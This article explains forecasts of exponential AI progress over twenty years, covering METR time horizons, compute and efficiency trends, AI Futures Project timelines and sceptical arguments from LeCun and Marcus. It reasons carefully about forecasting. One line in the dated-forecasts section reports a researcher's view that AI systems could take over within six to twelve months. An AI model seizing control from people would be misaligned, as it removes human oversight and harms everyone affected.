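# Forecasts of exponential AI progress over the next twenty years, and the case that no leap has yet been shown

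## What exponential growth in AI capability means, and what a leap would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2019 on the tests researchers use to compare them, and many forecasters expect them to keep improving at the same rate or faster. These forecasters essentially draw a curve through past results and extend it. Some of them predict that this will lead within a few years to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual work. Sceptics accept most of the past results, but ask what evidence justifies extending the curve so far, and whether any system has yet made the kind of leap that the boldest forecasts require.

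The dispute grew sharper in November 2026. Four researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models) had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before. A day later Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. On the other side, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous curves badly overstate what AI does in real work. Marcus had already objected in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that nobody had evidence of an important step towards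 broad superintelligence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's study "is missing too much" because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and reports that Cotra agrees the debate urgently needs more evidence.

Both sides lean on the words "exponential" and "leap", and both words have looser and stricter uses.

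### Exponential growth, doubling times and S-curves

A quantity grows *exponentially* when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. Savings that earn a fixed 5% a year, for example, double about every 14 years, whatever the balance. A quantity's *doubling time* is how long it would take to double at its current rate of growth, and under exponential growth it stays constant.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year, and four months gives 2^3, or 8 times a year. After five years, the slower process has grown by a factor of about 380 and the faster one by about 33,000. After twenty years, the factors are about 21 billion and about a billion billion. A twenty-year forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and even more on the assumption that it stays constant.

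Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. On an ordinary scale it curves upwards, which people often mistake for a rising growth rate. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 adds one unit in its first step and eight in its last, but it doubles every time. Because all exponential growth produces increasingly large gains, such gains alone are not evidence that the growth rate has risen.

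An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint (the inflection point) and levels off at a ceiling. Its early part looks like an exponential with no ceiling, which makes forecasting difficult. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially double about once per period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
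|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, no realistic measurement of AI could distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when an S-curve is fitted only to data from its early part, small differences in the data give wildly different ceilings. So a record without any slowdown cannot rule out a ceiling a few doublings away. Growth must end eventually, but this is not evidence that it will end soon.

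### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Measuring whether AI capability has doubled requires a unit, and ordinary tests don't provide one. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, gives a score between 0 and 100%, and within a few years models usually score so high that it no longer distinguishes them (*saturation*). In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says his group wanted a single measure that they could plot across many years of progress. They chose the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human takes.

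*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts with timing people. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts at tasks of very different lengths. Picking out the shell script from four file names took three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and rewriting a trading-simulation tool to run far faster on graphics chips took eight hours. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one slow worker than the ordinary average does. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes, but the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers estimated the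 times for tasks where they had no human times.

Models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, inside a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models succeed often on short tasks and rarely on long ones, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline, separately for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

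Here p is the probability that the model completes a given task and t is the human time for that task. The fit supplies the other two numbers: h, the model's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is exactly one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h and log t cancel and p is 50%, which is why h has that name. (The logistic function is itself S-shaped, but here it runs along task length, not along time. Its use in the formula has no bearing on whether progress will level off.)

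Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. For a 15-minute task, log h − log t is log(60/15) = 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the predicted success rate is 77%. For a four-hour task, log h − log t is −2, and the predicted rate is 23%. The predicted rate reaches 80% at tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Marcus rests part of his case on this gap, since most employers would not call a model reliable if it fails half the time.

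The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues put at 207 days, about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole series after adding tasks in January.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually needs less time, since METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.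 The human times are for competent newcomers without background knowledge of the project, working on self-contained problems that software can score.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, which would shift the line on the logarithmic chart upwards without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by re-running the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, the slope would be wrong, and ErnestScribbler could not check that without more data from METR.

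Time horizons stop being a useful measure over twenty years. A one-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would by then reach about ten million years of one person's working time. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox doubts that horizons mean much even past one year, because people might be able to split almost any problem into year-long pieces.

The other common measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as combining many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a rise of about five ECI points has accompanied each doubling of the 80% horizon.

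If that rule holds, the same progress appears as a steady climb in points on one chart and as exponential growth on the other. "Exponential" describes growth in a chosen measure, and no one has a unit for capability itself. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that even calling a model a "big leap" presupposes a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter".

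### Three senses of "leap"

Exponential growth does not require a leap. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, it held for more than 50 years. The pace did not rise, and in 1975 Gordon Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two. No single chip had to break from the trend, and a chip with twice as many components was still the same sort of device. Those doublings still led to the personal computer. A forecast of steady exponential growth in AI is therefore consistent with no leap having occurred, but a forecast of superintelligence within a year requires the growth rate itself to rise.

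People who say that AI has made a leap may mean a *jump*, a single model that scores well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was a jump in ship length. It was so much longer than its predecessors that no builder exceeded it for about forty years, and shipbuilding as a whole did not speed up. A candidate in AI is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, double that of a model released two months earlier. A seven-month doubling time predicts a rise of about 22% over two months. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Its lower end is below the estimate for the previous leader, so the apparent jump may have been large or just noise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant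 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

*Acceleration* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. On a horizon chart it appears as a shorter doubling time. The cost of reading a human genome fell for years at about the pace of Moore's law, then fell much faster from around 2008, because new sequencing machines did the same job more cheaply. Fox sees the doubling time of AI horizons shortening to about three and a half months during 2024. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures and found one on three, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

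A jump and an acceleration are easy to confuse at first, but they lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that horizons start at one hour and double every six months, reaching 16 hours after two years. If one model makes a jump worth a full doubling at the start and the old rate then resumes, horizons reach 32 hours after two years, only six months ahead of the original trend. If the doubling time instead falls to three months, they reach 256 hours. After one month, however, the jump looks far more impressive, with horizons at about 2.2 hours compared with 1.3 for the acceleration. A startling new model is therefore weak evidence that the trend has become faster. The trend can also become faster without a startling model to mark the change.

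Anthropic's recent progress can be read as a single step or as a lasting speed-up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that from the public models alone one can argue for a step at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks this account fails once Anthropic's internal models are included, because they point to a lasting speed-up. Outsiders cannot test those models.

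"Leap" can also mean a new kind of ability, something earlier systems could not do at all, even poorly or rarely. The first telephones carried a voice, which no telegraph could do. They worked over only a few miles when the telegraph already crossed the Atlantic, so they would have looked like a step backwards on a chart of distance.

A time horizon is badly suited to detecting this sort of change. In the formula, p never reaches zero, so the invented model with the one-hour horizon still has a predicted 5% chance at a 32-hour task, and a better model has a higher chance. The method can therefore show only differences of degree between models. The horizon could double ten more times while models did the same sorts of work at greater length, and a wholly new ability would not show up on the chart if none of METR's tasks required it.

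## The case for rapid growth over the next twenty years

The idea that AI will improve ever faster is much older than METR's charts. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The American inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued more broadly that each generation of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so progress keeps speeding up. He called this the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, meaning change too fast for unaided people to follow.

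In 2020 Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on "biological anchors". It used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. She then projected when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient training methods. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

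More recent forecasts expect the major milestones much sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by about the end of 2027. The scenario came from the AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon do enough research to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It concludes that further acceleration can't be ruled out, but doesn't predict it.

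Most of these works argue that AI capability will keep rising as long as its inputs do, because the inputs grow exponentially and capability has risen along with them.

### The inputs

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The total calculation this takes is called *training compute*. Companies can increase it by buying more or better chips. They can also improve *algorithmic efficiency*, which means finding methods that get more out of each calculation. Genewein and colleagues collect the following growth rates.

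| Input | Growth per year | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar of hardware | about 1.5 times | six decades |
| Investment in hardware | about 2.5 times | one decade |
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 4 times | one decade |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 to 6 times | up to one decade |

The first two rates multiply to 3.75, which roughly accounts for the fourfold growth in the largest training runs. Efficiency gains come on top of that growth. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs, and the computation needed to match that result has since fallen about threefold a year. Most of the savings came from many small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

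Forecasters combine all of this into *effective compute*, the computation that older methods would have needed to get the same result. Multiplying the factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a factor of 10 per year. They use a low estimate of efficiency gains, threefold a year. A more recent estimate, which compares models across many benchmarks, is about sixfold a year and would give 22.5. Even if growth continues at a steady rate, the choice between these two estimates changes projected effective compute about a thousandfold after ten years and a millionfold after twenty.

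The same trends make existing AI cheaper to run. If better chips and methods cut the cost of a given AI task fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year depending on the estimate, though some of the drop reflects competition between sellers. Genewein and colleagues conclude that work at today's level of AI ability will probably become a cheap commodity even if the best models stop improving. This is the safest part of the case for rapid change because it requires no new abilities, but cheaper access to today's abilities falls well short of superintelligence.

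### From compute to capability

Capability has so far risen with effective compute. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could stay on topic for only a couple of paragraphs. GPT-4, released in 2023 with roughly 300,000 times the effective compute, could write working code and outscore most students on college entrance exams. This did not surprise the researchers who had studied *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as its training compute grows.

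In 2024, when many observers thought progress was stalling, companies found another way to use computation. They gave models problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. GPT-4 had scored only slightly above chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts mostly get wrong even with Google. In late 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored about 70%, roughly as well as people with doctorates in the subject. Companies also let models reason for longer before answering, and built harnesses that let them work through many steps. People who argued in early 2025 for AGI by 2030 expected at least one more advance of this kind within four years, since one had appeared every year or two.

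Forecasters of rapid growth had another reason to expect large practical effects from gradual improvement. Suppose booking a trip takes 20 steps, and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the booking in 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. A small gain in accuracy at each step thus turns a useless assistant into a fairly good one.

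But nobody knows how capability will respond to much larger amounts of compute. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, then growing it tenfold a year gives the same modest gain every year. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between, and they point out that scaling laws eventually level off and sometimes break down. In the first case, companies need exponential growth in their inputs to keep progress steady, and progress would slow soon after that growth did.

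### What twenty years of doublings would mean

METR's time horizons avoid part of this problem because they measure results, not inputs, but extending them for twenty years creates a different one. With a seven-month doubling time, a one-hour horizon doubles about 34 times and reaches ten million working years. With a four-month doubling time, it doubles 60 times and reaches a task that nobody could set or check, because it would occupy all eight billion people on Earth for about 72,000 years of full-time work.

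Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so the horizon has to double a little more than seven times to reach a working year. That happens in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months and in mid-2028 if it doubles every four. Either way, the horizon passes the longest task anyone could plausibly test within about five years, which leaves some fifteen years of the forecast without measurements to support them.

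Extending a trend without considering its cause produces nonsense in other fields too. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300 in three years. Three more years at that rate would bring it to $9 trillion, and another three to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times what the world now produces in a year. Investors don't expect this, because they think about what drives revenue and what will stop it growing.

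In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, one participant concedes that all trends end but argues that people who predict a trend is about to end have a worse record than those who predict it will continue. Another adds that if progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, there is a two-in-three chance of AGI within five to ten years. Extrapolating the trend is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about its causes. It gives much less support to a twenty-year forecast, which would have to assume that the trend lasts about three times as long as it has been measured so far.

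Even forecasters with short timelines have come to distrust the time-horizon trend by itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. The first is that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. The second is that people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer greatly changes the predicted date.

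Their preferred alternative is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract one, since an uplift of one means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a remainder of 0.5. One doubling makes that 1, which means twice the original speed, and the next makes it 2, which means three times the original speed. A forecast of exponential progress for twenty years needs a mechanism that can keep working after today's causes have run out, and AI that does AI research is the main candidate. Projecting uplift forward is still extrapolation, but uplift is much closer to that mechanism.

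### Money, power and chips

The strongest objection to the case is that the inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at close to their recent pace. If companies invested $500 billion in AI hardware this year and that investment grew 2.5 times a year, it would exceed the world's annual output, about $111 trillion, within six years. Physical limits would arrive just as soon. Calculations from early 2025 suggested that if chip sales held steady, AI chips would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need more than 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce about five times as many as it did then, but producing fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.

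The supply of people also limits progress. If research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, a constant rate of progress requires ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by early 2025, and at that rate it would have about 300 million twenty years later.

Few forecasters dispute that progress will slow, but they disagree about when. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. *The case for AGI by 2030* puts the slowdown between about 2028 and 2032. It argues that either AI becomes good enough to advance its own development before money and chips run short, or progress slows a good deal, so it is not really a forecast of twenty years of steady growth. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it becomes less likely to arrive in any given year.

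一色 writes in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press report, that the AI Futures Project included shortages of power, data centres and chips in the model it published in December 2025. The typical forecast dates shifted later by about four years, to May 2031 for AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence.

One reply is that better methods could make up for slower spending. If investment stopped growing, chips that improve 1.5 times a year and methods that improve threefold would still raise effective compute 4.5 times a year. A thousandfold increase would then take about four and a half years, compared with three years at tenfold annual growth. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute, so a shortage of chips and people would slow efficiency gains too. If those gains fell to 1.5 times a year, the same thousandfold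 increase would take eight and a half years.

The other reply is that AI could do the research. Models do not need decades of education, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. If better models find better methods, and those methods produce still better models, growth could continue without more money, or even speed up. In the extreme version, which forecasters call a *software-only singularity*, AI improves its own software so quickly that progress needs no additional chips. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several models, including a simple one by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence about a year from now if such a feedback loop is possible.

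This loop follows the mathematics of *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that grows, rather than ordinary exponential growth. If AI capability took twelve months to double, then six, then three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, the total time would never exceed 24 months. Capability would become infinite after two years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and diminishing returns to slow growth well before then, producing an S-curve, but they say nobody knows at what level of ability this would happen. AI speeds up research while harder problems slow it down, and over many years a small difference between the two rates decides the outcome. That difference is very hard to measure early on. The best-known attempt is METR's, which found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace.

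The growth of compute is well documented over a decade or more, but it is likely to slow within a few years. Growth through the 2030s would then depend on the feedback loop, so the case for the full twenty years rests almost entirely on the part of the argument with the shortest record.

### Dated forecasts

The forecasts with the nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which uses three milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

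On 10 November 2026, after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues said they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Until recently, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both new forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The group warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

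The group extended the recent improvement in AI's *research taste* (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) in a straight line and got a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Doing the same with the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles at each level of automation gives late 2027. Fitting an exponential curve to the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is their interpretation of METR's estimate. The median moves later if those histories must also match the smaller speed-up estimated for May.

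Four methods give dates within about eighteen months of each other, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. That evidence comes largely from Anthropic and includes its employees' impressions of their own productivity. If those impressions are too generous, or if Anthropic has had an unusually good year, several of the dates would be wrong in the same direction. The forecasters do not claim much precision. Another member of the AI Futures Project guessed that the biggest source of an earlier disagreement with Kokotajlo about automated coders was a "pure vibes-level" difference about how quickly coding agents were improving.

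In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

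Broader groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. In late 2023, the AI Impacts survey asked thousands of published AI researchers for their views.

| Forecast | Date made | What would have to arrive | When | Condition |
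|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researcher that a company prefers to all human ones | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system", whose tests include assembling a model car | October 2032 | none |
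| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | the same | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | late 2023 | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | science continues without major disruption |
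| AI Impacts | late 2023 | full automation of every occupation | 50% by 2116 | science continues without major disruption |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could be superhuman at AI research without being able to run a law firm. The DeepMind report sets a far lower bar for AGI than most forecasts in the table, requiring roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, it requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so about ten times faster.

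Different definitions do not explain the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would easily satisfy the panel's definition. The AI Futures Project gives such AI roughly even odds of arriving within about a year, while the panel's median expert expects AI that meets the panel's definition around 2050, if it arrives this century at all. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, but a single report would have to be extraordinarily informative to close a gap of more than twenty years.

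Small changes to a survey question can produce huge changes in the answers. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected every *occupation* to be automated 69 years after machines beat people at every *task*, although an occupation is hard to describe except as a set of tasks. Answers like these suggest that many respondents have no settled model of the next few decades. The answers are poor evidence for any particular year, though they are good evidence that researchers disagree with the AI Futures Project.

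### How earlier forecasts fared

Cotra's 2020 estimate now looks too late to almost everyone who expects AGI soon. Participants in an Astral Codex Ten discussion trace most of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress. Only one study had measured it when she wrote, and she rounded down a figure that was already far too low. One critic there suspects that social pressure also pushed her toward a more respectable date, because her later revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none simply corrected that rate. The reply is that rounding the figure higher would still have given a date much too late. On either account, a forecast built on a mechanism can miss by decades because of one poorly measured input, and current estimates of efficiency still differ by a factor of two per year.

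Kokotajlo's better-known success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's near future that he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that, four years later, it reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. This judgement deserves some caution because it comes from a co-author of Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative because it had to describe what happens after AI takes over its own development, while the earlier story mostly continued trends.

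Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year but their medians were somewhat later, so the scenario was never a prediction that 2027 was more likely than not. Alexander suggested reading it as what an unusually fast future might look like, at about the 80th percentile of speed.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the AI 2027 scenario, which they had co-written, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each numerical prediction a score, where 1 meant that reality had kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 that it had moved half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it somewhat later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, once they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff.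 By July, with more data, they had raised the overall score to about 0.75.

The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's valuation also grew more slowly than predicted, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Whether time horizons grew faster or slower than predicted depends on which curve is used, because the published graph contained a mistake. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the intended trajectory.

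Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that the 65% average mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of software research had reached only 17% of its predicted level. Everything later in the *AI 2027* scenario depends on that speed-up, so the most important prediction had done worst. The reply on the same page was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, and revenue is hard to earn without useful products. Lifland and colleagues now estimate from METR's figures that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. If so, it went from far behind schedule to ahead in under a year, which could mean that the feedback loop has started or that nobody can yet measure it well.

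Other forecasters have also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In early 2025, an extension of METR's trend implied that models would manage six-hour tasks by the end of 2026. About ten months before that date, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that length. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This counts against the panel's late dates, but only partly, because an expert can be wrong about test scores and still be right that high scores will take a long time to lead to AGI.

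Researchers who follow the field most closely have been surprised too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected time horizons to be about four times METR's figures when software tasks are easy and cheap to check. He now estimates about twenty times, and thinks more than a hundred is plausible. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

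One very short-term forecast can soon be tested. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for naming a date at all, but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 at the start of 2025, 2028 by that spring and the end of 2029 by August. His median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November 2026 he and his colleagues brought their date for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. These dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series, and forecasters should change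 their minds with the evidence. But in August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had barely changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of its model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, yet less than three months later the group accepted that this had happened.

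## The sceptical case that no leap has been shown

Forecasts of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 assume that AI will soon do things it cannot do today. Sceptics question these forecasts for different reasons. Some think today's methods cannot produce general intelligence, however much companies spend on them. Some expect AGI, but later than the boldest forecasters do. Others think the date matters less than people suppose, because even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy. Evidence against one of these positions may be irrelevant to the other two.

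### Doubts about the method

Most of today's leading AI systems are *large language models* (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind them, believes that developing LLMs further will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build *world models*, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly.

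LeCun compares text with sight to argue that training on text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports a February 2026 speech in which he put the internet's public text at about 10^14 bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. For a child awake eleven hours a day, or about 16,000 hours in total, that is nearly two megabytes a second. But much of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, and people born blind take in far less data yet reason as well as anyone else.

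LeCun also argues that an *agent*, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, must predict the consequences of its actions, and that LLMs can't do this. This now looks wrong for software, since LLM agents complete programming work that takes people hours. He accepts that LLMs do well in code, mathematics and law, because language supports reasoning in those fields. His claim is more plausible for the physical world, where no robot can yet do what a cat can.

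LeCun's view barely changed in 2026. In March, he granted that LLMs were becoming really good at writing code but denied that this would lead to human-level intelligence (The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He came closest to a concession in June, when he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). In July, he again explained why he thinks LLMs are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October, he was still unconcerned about AI's dangers (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

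The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees more use for LLMs, as components to be combined with *symbolic* AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. He thinks companies have already begun to do this. In May 2026 he argued that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses rather than from larger models. A model that can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again will complete tasks it would fail if it had to answer at once, so its score rises without any change to the model itself.

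This matters for forecasts because the gain from first adding a code interpreter comes only once. If tools explain most of the gains, further gains will need further tools, and automatic checks help most in coding and mathematics. But the effects of tools and models are hard to separate, because companies also use automatic checks to train reasoning models, and the resulting improvements stay in the model. Testing Marcus's explanation would require running older and newer models in the same harness and measuring how much of the improvement remained.

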